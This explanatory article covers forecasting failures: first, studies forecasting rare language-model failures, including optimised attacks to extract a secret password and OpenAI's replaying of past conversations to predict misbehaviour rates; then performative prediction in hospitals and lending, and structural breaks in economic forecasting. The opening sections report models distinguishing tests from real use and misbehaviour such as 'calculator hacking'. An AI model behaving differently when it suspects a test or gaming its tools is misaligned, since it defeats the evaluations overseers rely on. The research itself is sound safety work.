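Real conversations provide some evidence that forecasts can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had generated their test requests from a set prompt for each substance, so those requests may have been more alike. Either a mixture of different kinds of request or a curved relationship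 could explain the difference in results.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split sets of prompts into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the error in forecasting deployment failures from the test. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The error fell by a factor of less than 6 when they instead corrected the forecasts afterwards, trained the model directly to keep the password secret, or did both.

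A model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In a version of the method without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, the main version blocks adjustments that would directly raise a prompt's risk, and with it the highest probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tested them on new sets of the same kinds of prompt used in training, so they do not show that the method protects against kinds of attack left out of training.

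### Replaying past conversations

Developers can also make the test more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and other researchers at OpenAI describe a way to do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, after removing identifying details.
2. Delete the last answer and have the unreleased model write a new one.
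3. Use another model to search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After release, count them again in real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations, it labelled about 99% or more of each set of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

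The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, while tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before did so in seven.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the replay forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited use because a developer does not know before release which rates will change.

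The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that neither the model nor the requests differed from real use. The large errors remained, so most of the problem lay in the replay system. Without the errors it introduced, the worst forecast for any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was in software that generated answers differently from the live product, and they have since corrected it.

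Replays are especially hard when a model edits files or uses other software, because the result of each action depends on the state of that software. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers instead had a second model imitate the software's responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which employees worked with the company's coding agent. Without extra information, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the second model also had the original code, records of earlier responses and read-only access to some services, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

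Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations, a problem OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts are still informative, considering that the conversations are older than the models, but the result does not show that public chats would work as well for coding agents.

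Simple replays will probably miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose the failure occurs only in one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of all conversations. The failure rate within that group is 1%, so a test of 1,000 such conversations should find about ten failures. Multiplying 1% by the group's share gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million.

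To do this, the developer must know which conversations are risky and how common they are. Past use may not contain this information. If a new model can operate software that the old one could not, few users will have asked the old one for such work, so reweighting their conversations would not help. Users may also change their requests once they learn what the new model can do, as discussed in "When using the model changes the process".

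## When using the model changes the process

Users' requests change after a new language model comes out. This is an example of performativity, the effect of a model's predictions on the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Predictions usually have this effect by influencing decisions. For example, doctors treat the patients a model flags. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of drivers crowding onto the route that an app predicts will be fastest.

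In a causal graph, deployment adds a new path from the inputs to the outcome:

patient's condition → prediction → treatment → outcome

A performative change happens only because people use the model, whereas an outside change, such as a new virus, would have happened anyway. To tell them apart, an engineer has to estimate what would have happened without the model. If every doctor in a hospital uses it, the hospital's current records may not contain the information needed for that estimate.

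### A useful model that seems to get worse

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. With usual care, 40 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 40%.

Doctors then start giving every flagged patient an extra treatment that prevents half of the deteriorations. Only 20 flagged patients now deteriorate, so precision falls to 20%. Recall falls from 47% (40 of 85) to 31% (20 of 65), and the error rate rises from 10.5% to 12.5%. Under a definition of failure based on expected loss, the model has become worse, even though it ranks patients by their risk under usual care exactly as well as before and its use has prevented 20 deteriorations.

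Retraining can turn the apparent failure into a real one. In the new records, the kind of patients the model used to flag have a 20% risk, so the retrained model will predict 20% for them. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they will stop treating this group, and 40% will deteriorate again. The next update will raise the prediction to 40% and doctors will resume treatment, so the predictions will keep alternating between 40% and 20%.

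*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same danger for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a serious pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Women with high scores may receive aspirin, which lowers their risk, so a score refitted to their records could dangerously underestimate the risk for similar women. An engineer could try to correct for the treatment, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that medical records may not show that a score prompted anyone to intervene.

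### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general framework for this problem. They replace the fixed distribution of the data with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's expected loss on the data it helps to produce is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

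Here Z stands for a case's inputs and outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model again.

To see the difference, suppose that the hospital's doctors respond gradually. If the model predicts a risk of s for the flagged group, they treat a share 2s of those patients. Treatment still halves the 40% risk, so the share who deteriorate is

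0.40 × (1 − ½ × 2s) = 0.40 − 0.40s

A prediction of 40% leads doctors to treat 80% of the group, and 24% of all patients deteriorate. After retraining, the model predicts 24%, doctors treat fewer patients, and 30.4% deteriorate. The next three predictions are 30.4%, 27.8% and 28.9%, approaching the stable value of 0.40 / 1.40, or 28.6%. With squared error as the loss, the optimal prediction is 33.3%.

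| Model | Predicted risk | Treated | Deteriorate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 80% | 24.0% | 0.208 |
| Performatively optimal | 33.3% | 67% | 26.7% | 0.200 |
| Performatively stable | 28.6% | 57% | 28.6% | 0.204 |

The optimal model overstates the risk, so more patients are treated and fewer deteriorate, which tends to lower squared error. The stable model's prediction exactly matches the data that result from its use, but more patients deteriorate than under either of the others. The original model has the highest loss and the best results for patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar objection to stability as a goal. A person whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated might receive a stable score of 30%, and so a milder treatment than the untreated risk warrants.

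Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining converges. They call D(θ) ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some amount moves the distribution by at most ε times that amount. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

where γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the data or parameters change. For squared error in the hospital example, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. It is 0.40, and each round of retraining reduces the distance from the stable value to 40% of what it was: from 11.4 percentage points to 4.6, then 1.8.

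The 30% treatment threshold violates this condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can change whether the whole group is treated. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail to converge if the loss is not smooth or not strongly curved. When all the conditions hold and predictions have little influence, the stable and optimal models are close together.

The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption would be false if doctors saw most flagged patients do well and stopped trusting the flags, a risk that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) raises. The framework also cannot represent a hospital without a model, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, so it cannot express whether deploying one helped.

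### Self-fulfilling predictions

The hospital's predictions were self-defeating, because acting on them made them less accurate. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges borrowers it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group's default rate is 20% plus a fifth of the rate the bank predicts. If the bank keeps retraining its model, the prediction settles at 25%, which matches the observed default rate even though the bank's pricing causes a fifth of the defaults.

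People may also shift their choices towards a prediction when no one else is deciding for them. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI system had predicted. The system's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though its prediction method never changed.

In medicine, a self-fulfilling prediction can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients most likely to survive, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so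 the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Withholding radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours lowers total survival from 50% to 40%, but it raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups widens.

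In the other hospital, treating the flagged patients narrowed the gap, and the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.61 although patients did better. What a change in AUROC means therefore depends on who received treatment before and after deployment, as a table by van Amsterdam and colleagues shows:

| Treated after deployment | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
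| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results apply to a model with one binary input and assume that the mix of patients stays the same. The researchers recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper trial. In their numerical experiments, harmful models could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme.

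A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of, say, 40%, 40% have the outcome. They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. In their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated is therefore useless for deciding on treatment.

A loss of calibration alone does not show whether the model helped. The cancer centre's model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% survived, which suggests that using the model did harm. The hospital's model predicted 40% deterioration and 20% deteriorated, which suggests that using it helped. However, an outside change could have produced either result.

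Self-fulfilling predictions also prevent people from learning that a model is wrong or out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The rule might exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology later improved enough to save many of them, the hospital's data would not show it, because none of them would receive ECMO.

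The learning problem remains even if the prediction was correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts a prediction as self-fulfilling when acting on it changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the record looks the same whether the patient would have died anyway or treatment would have saved them.

### Monitoring patients who receive usual care

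One way to monitor a model despite these effects is to look only at patients who did not receive the extra treatment, but this can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the hospital's doctors give the extra treatment to 80 of the 100 flagged patients, chosen without regard to how they would otherwise fare. The model is wrong about 12 of the other 20 flagged patients and 45 of the 900 unflagged ones, an error rate of 6.2%. If all 1,000 patients received usual care, the error rate would be 10.5%. The first rate is lower because it excludes most of the flagged patients, whom the model gets wrong more often.

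But 8 of the 20 untreated flagged patients deteriorate, which is still 40%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, prove that engineers can monitor outcomes at each level of predicted risk in this way, without knowing how doctors choose whom to treat, if one of two conditions holds:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would do under usual care. If doctors also act on other recorded facts, the engineer can compare patients who match on those too.
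- Doctors do select patients, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if they treat the sickest-looking patients, only 30% of the untreated flagged patients may deteriorate, instead of 40%. A rise from 30% to 37% then means that the risk for the whole flagged group has risen by seven points.

The second condition would not hold if doctors noticed that the model was getting worse and relied more on their own judgement. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, doctors changed their behaviour at the same time as the model got worse, and the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%. They consider such exact timing unlikely.

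Too much trust in the model can also delay an alarm. Suppose the usual-care risk of flagged patients rises from 40% to 55%. Detecting this takes about 67 untreated flagged patients, by the formula used earlier for the lender. If the hospital flags 100 patients a month and doctors treat half of them, detection takes about six weeks. If they treat 95%, it takes more than a year. In the simulations, too much trust substantially delayed alarms when the risk had changed most among high-risk patients, but made little difference when the change was spread symmetrically across high and low risks.

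Feng and colleagues also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, with a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020, although the monitoring statistic had started to rise in May. The hospital had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health, so the cause of the alarm was unclear. The test was also retrospective, and the doctors had not been acting on the model's predictions, so the data could not show how well the method handles feedback from a model in use.

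### What randomised treatment adds

A hospital can avoid relying on assumptions about how doctors choose treatments by randomising some of those choices. Suppose each flagged patient has a 25% chance of receiving usual care. Of 100 flagged patients, about 25 receive it, and 10 of those deteriorate. Counting each of the 10 four times gives an estimate that 40 of the 100 would deteriorate under usual care. The estimate is right on average, even if doctors know things that the records omit, because chance decided who received which care.

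*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares randomised and ordinary data in simulations. Its example is a model that predicts whether patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days, with and without a follow-up appointment. It also compares three things a hospital could monitor: average predictive values (such as precision), predictive values within chosen groups, and whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group.

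With ordinary data, averages are identifiable only if every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment and the records contain every relevant factor that influenced doctors' decisions. An accurate model makes the first requirement more likely to fail, because doctors have more reason to follow it. The check for extreme risks needs only the second requirement, because it compares each patient's outcome with the model's prediction for the treatment that patient received.

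A naive monitor that ignored doctors' responses raised alarms fastest when risks changed for everyone, partly because precision had already dropped on deployment, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that took account of doctors' responses, the check for extreme risks consistently had the best chance of detecting a failure. Randomising treatment sped up detection when risks changed under the treatment that doctors otherwise rarely gave, and slowed it when risks changed under the common one, but it made little difference to the check for extreme risks. A hospital might therefore be able to monitor such a model without randomising anyone's care, provided that its records are complete and the model's predicted risks were initially accurate for every group.

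Predicting the outcome separately for each treatment also avoids much of the original paradox. In the first hospital, the forecast "40% with usual care, 20% with extra treatment" would stay true however many patients doctors treated. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It would not work if, for instance, patients changed their own behaviour after hearing that they were at high risk.

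### Withholding predictions from some patients

Safe retraining needs data that the model has not influenced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and engineers train the next version on the outcomes. Patients who had a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because doctors decided not to treat them partly because of the score.

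A small holdout set produces an inaccurate new score, while a large one leaves many people without the benefit of the current score. Suppose each patient without a score suffers one unit of harm, and errors in the new score cause every other patient 10/n units of harm, where n is the size of the holdout set. For 100,000 patients, the total harm is about n + 1,000,000/n units. It is lowest, at 2,000 units, when n is 1,000, or 1% of patients. Halving or doubling n raises the total to 2,500 units.

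For repeated updates in a changing population of size N, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large would have only about 100 times the cost. They admit that withholding scores from a holdout set looks ethically doubtful, but argue that scoring everyone is often worse, because retraining on distorted records makes the score inaccurate for everyone, while a holdout set limits the harm to a few people.

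This argument compares totals, so it does not settle whether a hospital may deny a particular pregnant woman a score that would probably help her, mainly to benefit later patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the question in terms of benefit, harm, autonomy and justice, and compares holdout sets with randomised trials. One difference is that doctors in a trial are usually unsure which option is better, whereas a hospital that already uses a score presumably believes it helps.

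Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether using a model helps patients. The trial gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients measures the effect of using it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable, because other things may have changed in the meantime.

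### Rejected borrowers and borrowers who adapt

Lenders have a similar problem with missing outcomes. Suppose a lender rejects 200 applicants a month because its model predicts that 30% of them would default. If the true figure is 10%, the lender is turning away good customers, but it will never find out because it can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If the model approves people who cannot repay, the lender finds out after 90 days. Engineers who look only at labelled loans will therefore miss the mistaken rejections.

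Retraining a model on approved loans can also make its predictions misleading. Suppose loan officers approve low-income applicants only if an interview goes well, and the data doesn't include the interview. Perhaps 8% of these borrowers default, but 25% of all low-income applicants would if they were approved. A model trained on these borrowers' records would predict a default rate of about 8% for low-income applicants, and the lender would lose money if it used the model without the interviews.

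The lender could approve a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject. After a year it would have made 120 such loans, and it would expect 36 defaults if the model was right and 12 if the true rate was 10%. Each loan would represent 20 similar applicants. If a default costs £2,000, the experiment could cost the lender £72,000 before interest. The lender would bear most of this loss, unlike a hospital that withholds scores from its patients, though borrowers who default would suffer too.

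Applicants may also change what the model sees. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants can alter some features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score, without changing whether they will repay. Each applicant weighs the gain against the effort, which leads to

x_new = x − εθ

where x is the feature, θ is its weight in the predicted risk, and ε is larger when the feature is easier to change. If θ is 0.5 and ε is 2, every applicant closes one credit line. Someone with three open lines is now as risky as someone with four used to be, so the model underestimates everyone's risk until the lender retrains it. It still ranks applicants correctly, because they have all moved by the same amount. If only some of them knew how the score worked, the ranking would suffer too.

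## When the process itself changes

Some changes to the data-generating process would happen even if nobody used a model. For example, a war raises the price of gas, a government creates a new subsidy, or a new disease reaches hospitals. Engineers who know exactly how their past data was generated can then be badly wrong about what comes next. Much of the theory of such failures comes from economics, where forecasts have often failed and researchers have studied why.

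### Three ways a process can change

A model can fail when a known cause takes a new value. In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022, but it rose to 9.2%. Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* finds that commodity prices, which include energy, had the largest effect. Economists knew that higher energy prices raise inflation and could have calculated the effect of any given price, but they did not foresee the jump in prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

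A known mechanism can also change form, as when the energy supplier's customers began to heat their homes on mild mornings more often. An engineer can look in advance for new forms that would make the model fail, but she has to guess which ones are likely.

Finally, a new mechanism can appear. A large fall in output normally causes serious job losses, and in 2020 British output fell further than in any year on record. But the government introduced a furlough scheme that paid much of the wages of workers who had nothing to do, and unemployment rose far less than a standard model predicted. The model had no term for such a scheme, and economists had no earlier one to learn from. The forecasts became accurate again once economists could estimate the scheme's effect and add it to the model.

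The failed forecast was still useful because economists used the gap between predicted and actual unemployment to estimate how many jobs the scheme had saved.

### Whether a break occurs depends on the model

A structural break is a change in a relationship that a model treats as fixed. Clements and Hendry (2010) argue in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that whether a break occurs depends on the model as much as on the process.

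The supplier's customers heated their homes on 20% of mild mornings at first and on 40% after more people began to work from home. Suppose that households with someone at home heat on 60% of mild mornings and the others on 10%, and that the share with someone at home rose from 20% to 60%. A model that uses only temperature has a structural break, but one that also uses whether someone is at home does not, because both heating rates stayed the same and only the mix of households changed.

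Even with the richer model, anyone forecasting next winter's heating has to forecast how many people will work from home. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, makes the same point about the oil crisis of the mid-1970s. Inflation models that left out oil prices would have failed, but so would models that included them, unless they predicted the crisis. Afterwards, a model with oil prices could explain the inflation, while one without them would still fit badly. Adding a model of oil supply would only have moved the unpredicted change to another equation.

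### A jump in the mean

Suppose a small hospital admits 10 emergency patients a week on average. After an unusual week, admissions return halfway to that average, apart from chance variation:

next week = 10 + 0.5 × (this week − 10) + chance

After a week with 14 admissions, the best forecast is 12. Then a neighbouring hospital closes and the long-run average jumps from 10 to 15. This is a location shift, an unexpected change in the long-run average of the variable being forecast. The forecaster doesn't know about the closure and keeps using the old model. The table compares the old model's average error with that of a forecast that repeats last week's figure, starting from a week with 10 admissions.

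| Weeks since the closure | Average admissions | Error of the old model | Error of "same as last week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 14.375 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 14.69 | 2.5 | 0.31 |

The old model forecasts a return towards 10 every week, while admissions are really moving towards 15. Its average error is

(1 − ρ) × (new mean − old mean)

where ρ is the share of the gap that remains after one week, here 0.5. The error stays at 2.5 until someone changes the model. Repeating last week's figure works better from the second week because that figure already reflects the closure, even if the forecaster has never heard of it.

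A change in the speed of return does much less damage if the mean stays the same. Suppose the neighbouring hospital stays open, but admissions now close only a fifth of the gap to the mean each week. After 14 admissions, the true average for the next week is 13.2 and the old model forecasts 12. After 6 admissions, the true average is 6.8 and the model forecasts 8. The forecast is 1.2 too low in the first case and 1.2 too high in the second, so the errors cancel over time. If the chance variation has a variance of 1, the slower return raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25, whereas the jump in the mean raises it to 7.25.

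### Seven sources of forecast error

Clements and Hendry divide forecast errors into seven sources and ask whether each makes forecasts wrong on average or only more variable.

| Source | Example at the hospital | Wrong on average? |
|---|---|---|
| A later shift in the long-run average | The neighbouring hospital closes | Yes |
| A later change in another relationship | Admissions return to the average more slowly | Not if the average stays the same |
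| A wrong average in the model of the past | The forecaster missed an earlier closure | Yes |
| Another error in the model's form | Admissions also depend on the week before last | Not necessarily |
| Errors in the data, especially the latest | Last week's count left out a ward | Often |
| Uncertain estimates | The value of 0.5 comes from a short record | Usually not |
| Chance | An unusually quiet week | No |

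Location shifts dominate because most of the other errors multiply a deviation from an average, and such deviations cancel out. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show this with a general model:

y = θ + β₁(z₁ − κ₁) + β₂(z₂ − κ₂) + … + chance

Here θ is the long-run average of the outcome, each z is an input, each κ is that input's average, and each β is a coefficient. If θ changes, every forecast is wrong on average by the size of the change. If the coefficients change or the forecaster leaves out some inputs, the average error is still zero as long as θ and every κ stay the same.

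The paper claims that this holds even if the inputs' averages change too, but that seems to require the forecaster to update those averages. For example, if β₁ is 2 and the average of z₁ rises by 1 while the outcome's average stays the same, the old model's forecasts would be 2 too high on average.

Whether location shifts do the most harm also depends on what the model forecasts. Clements and Hendry consider forecasts of economic totals, where they expect changes in the other coefficients to do much less harm. A model that ranks individuals can fail without any change in the average. If two equally large groups of loan applicants, rich and poor, swapped default rates, the overall default rate would stay the same, but the lender's model would favour the wrong people.

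### Why a causal model may not forecast best

In *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, Hendry (2017) concludes that after a location shift, a method with no causal content can forecast better than a correctly specified causal model. Castle, Clements and Hendry show that the old model's errors persist even if the forecaster knew the exact process that produced the past data.

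"Correctly specified" here means correct for the past. If the forecaster learned of the closure and changed the mean to 15, the causal model would again be more accurate, with an average squared error of 1 compared with 1.33 for "same as last week". The result also applies only to forecasting. If a health minister asked beforehand how a closure would affect admissions, last week's figure would not help. Clements and Hendry regard causal knowledge as essential for choosing policies.

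### Repairing forecasts after the shift

A forecaster can add the latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. In the second week after the closure, the old model forecasts 11.25. Adding the first week's error of 2.5 gives 13.75, which is right on average.

Another remedy is differencing, which means rewriting the model in terms of changes, so that the outdated mean drops out:

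next week = this week + 0.5 × (this week − last week)

In the second week this gives 12.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 13.75 again. For this simple model, the two remedies always give the same forecast.

Both remedies make forecasts noisier, because they treat last week's chance variation as if it predicted the future. In normal times they double the average squared error from 1 to 2. "Same as last week" has a lower average squared error, 1.33, but adapts more slowly.

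Castle, Clements and Hendry compare such methods to insurance. If the forecaster would otherwise take five weeks to correct the old model, "same as last week" saves about 21 units of squared error over those weeks, but it adds a third of a unit in each quiet week. It therefore reduces total error if fewer than about 64 quiet weeks separate one jump from the next. Breaks may be common enough in some real series to make such methods worthwhile. Hendry (2005) puts them at roughly 15% of years for British output since 1880, although their sizes vary.

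These corrections can also magnify the effect of a data error. If a clerk mistakenly records last week's admissions as 12.5 instead of 10, the old model's next forecast is 1.25 too high and the differenced model's is 3.75 too high. The forecaster cannot tell from one surprising number whether the process has changed or the number is wrong. According to Castle, Clements and Hendry, many past forecasts failed despite intercept corrections.

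Adapting a forecast to a changed process can greatly reduce its error. For years after the financial crisis of 2007–09, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility kept forecasting that productivity growth would soon return to its earlier rate, but it did not. Economics Observatory compares these forecasts with those of a method that replaces the old average with one estimated from very recent data. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 3.63 for the official forecasts and 1.21 for the adaptive ones, on an index where productivity in early 2009 equals 100.

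Some relationships between variables still hold after a shift because the variables shift together, which Hendry calls co-breaking. If a fuel tax raises prices by the same amount in two towns, forecasts of each town's price will fail, but the gap between them will remain predictable. Co-breaking is more useful when one variable shifts before the other. If wholesale gas prices affect household bills three months later in a stable way, a forecaster who sees wholesale prices jump can predict the jump in bills. Intercept corrections and differencing could not have improved the forecast for the first week after the hospital closed, because they adjust only after the outcome has changed.

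### When a change in speed moves the mean

The two changes in the hospital example, to the mean and to the speed of return, are not always separate. The same model can be written as

next week = c + ρ × this week + chance

and its long-run average is c / (1 − ρ). With c = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the average is 10. It rises to 15 if c rises to 7.5, but also if c stays at 5 and ρ rises to two thirds. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call the former a direct shift and the latter an induced shift.

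The difference matters whenever admissions are above or below their new average. After a week with 21 admissions, the forecast is 18 if the shift was direct and 19 if it was induced. A forecaster who estimates the new average correctly but misjudges the kind of shift will therefore make avoidable errors.

Their method first uses software to try adding a permanent step to the model at every possible date, and keeps the steps that are statistically significant. It then multiplies each of these steps by the series' previous value and tests whether to keep the step, the product or both. A retained product suggests that the speed of return changed.

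In simulations with 45 observations and two breaks, using steps alone worked well for direct shifts but usually gave the worst one-step forecasts after induced shifts. The two-stage method was generally reliable for both.

Results on real data were mixed. For British unemployment, the typical forecast error was 0.67 percentage points without any steps, 0.65 with steps alone, and 0.40 when the model also allowed the speed of return to have changed in the 1970s. For wages, ignoring the breaks worked best, with an error of 1.89, compared with 3.36 for steps alone and 2.59 for the two-stage method. The method also failed to correct forecasts of British output after the first lockdowns, the problem that had prompted the research. The researchers had to judge for themselves which months to treat as exceptional.

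### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry's 2017 paper distinguishes three reasons why an outcome can be unpredictable:

- **Intrinsic unpredictability.** The distribution is known, but chance decides each outcome, as at roulette.
- **Instance unpredictability.** The distribution is known to produce occasional extreme values, but nobody knows when the next will come or how large it will be.
- **Extrinsic unpredictability.** The distribution itself shifts in a way that nobody anticipated.

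People may mistake a shift for a run of extraordinary luck. During the financial crisis, investment managers complained of several events in a row that were many standard deviations from the past average. Even if extreme values are fairly common, a run of independent ones in the same direction is very unlikely, so a shift is a better explanation. At the hospital, 15 admissions in a week would have been more than four standard deviations above the old average, but that number is ordinary after the closure.

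Knowledge of the process supplies the right odds for roulette, and an insurer can use it to calculate how much money to hold in reserve for extreme values. Neither calculation prepares anyone for a shift, because both use the old distribution.

### When policy changes behaviour

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship economists estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

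Suppose a government has sometimes given households one-year tax cuts, and they have spent 20p of each extra pound and saved the rest. An economist estimates this figure correctly from decades of data. The government then makes the cut permanent. Households now expect the money every year, so they spend 90p of each extra pound, and the economist's forecast of their spending is far too low. People still plan their spending in the same way, but the effect of a tax cut depends on whether the policy is temporary or permanent, which the model left out.

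The Lucas critique is a problem for the premise that mechanisms can change separately, because a change in the government's behaviour also changes how households respond. Performativity is similar, except that people respond to a model's predictions or to decisions based on them.

Many economists responded by building models from the goals and expectations of households and firms, so that a new policy would change expectations within the model. Hendry objects that these models assume people know the distribution of future events, which they cannot know if it shifts unexpectedly. The Bank of England replaced one such model after it failed in the financial crisis, but the new model could not explain data already available when it was developed. Hendry is a committed critic of this approach. The failures do not show that simpler models would have foreseen the crisis, and his own paper includes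 a simple model that forecast growth in American output while output was falling sharply.

Economists can test whether a relationship is invariant to past changes in policy. They find the dates when the policy changed, then check whether the coefficients in the model of people's behaviour also changed on those dates. In the tax example, the effect of the cut on spending would increase from the year the cut became permanent, so the relationship would fail the test. A relationship that passes could still change under a policy that no government has tried.

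### Hospital models in the pandemic

Covid-19 simultaneously changed many parts of the process that produces hospital data. In April 2020, within a month of admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis because nurses reported getting too many. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues discussed the case in 2021 as an example of distribution shift.

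*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* examined how the number of alerts changed across a larger group of hospitals. EHRIntelligence reports that daily alerts in the study rose by 43% while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, so alerts per patient slightly more than doubled.

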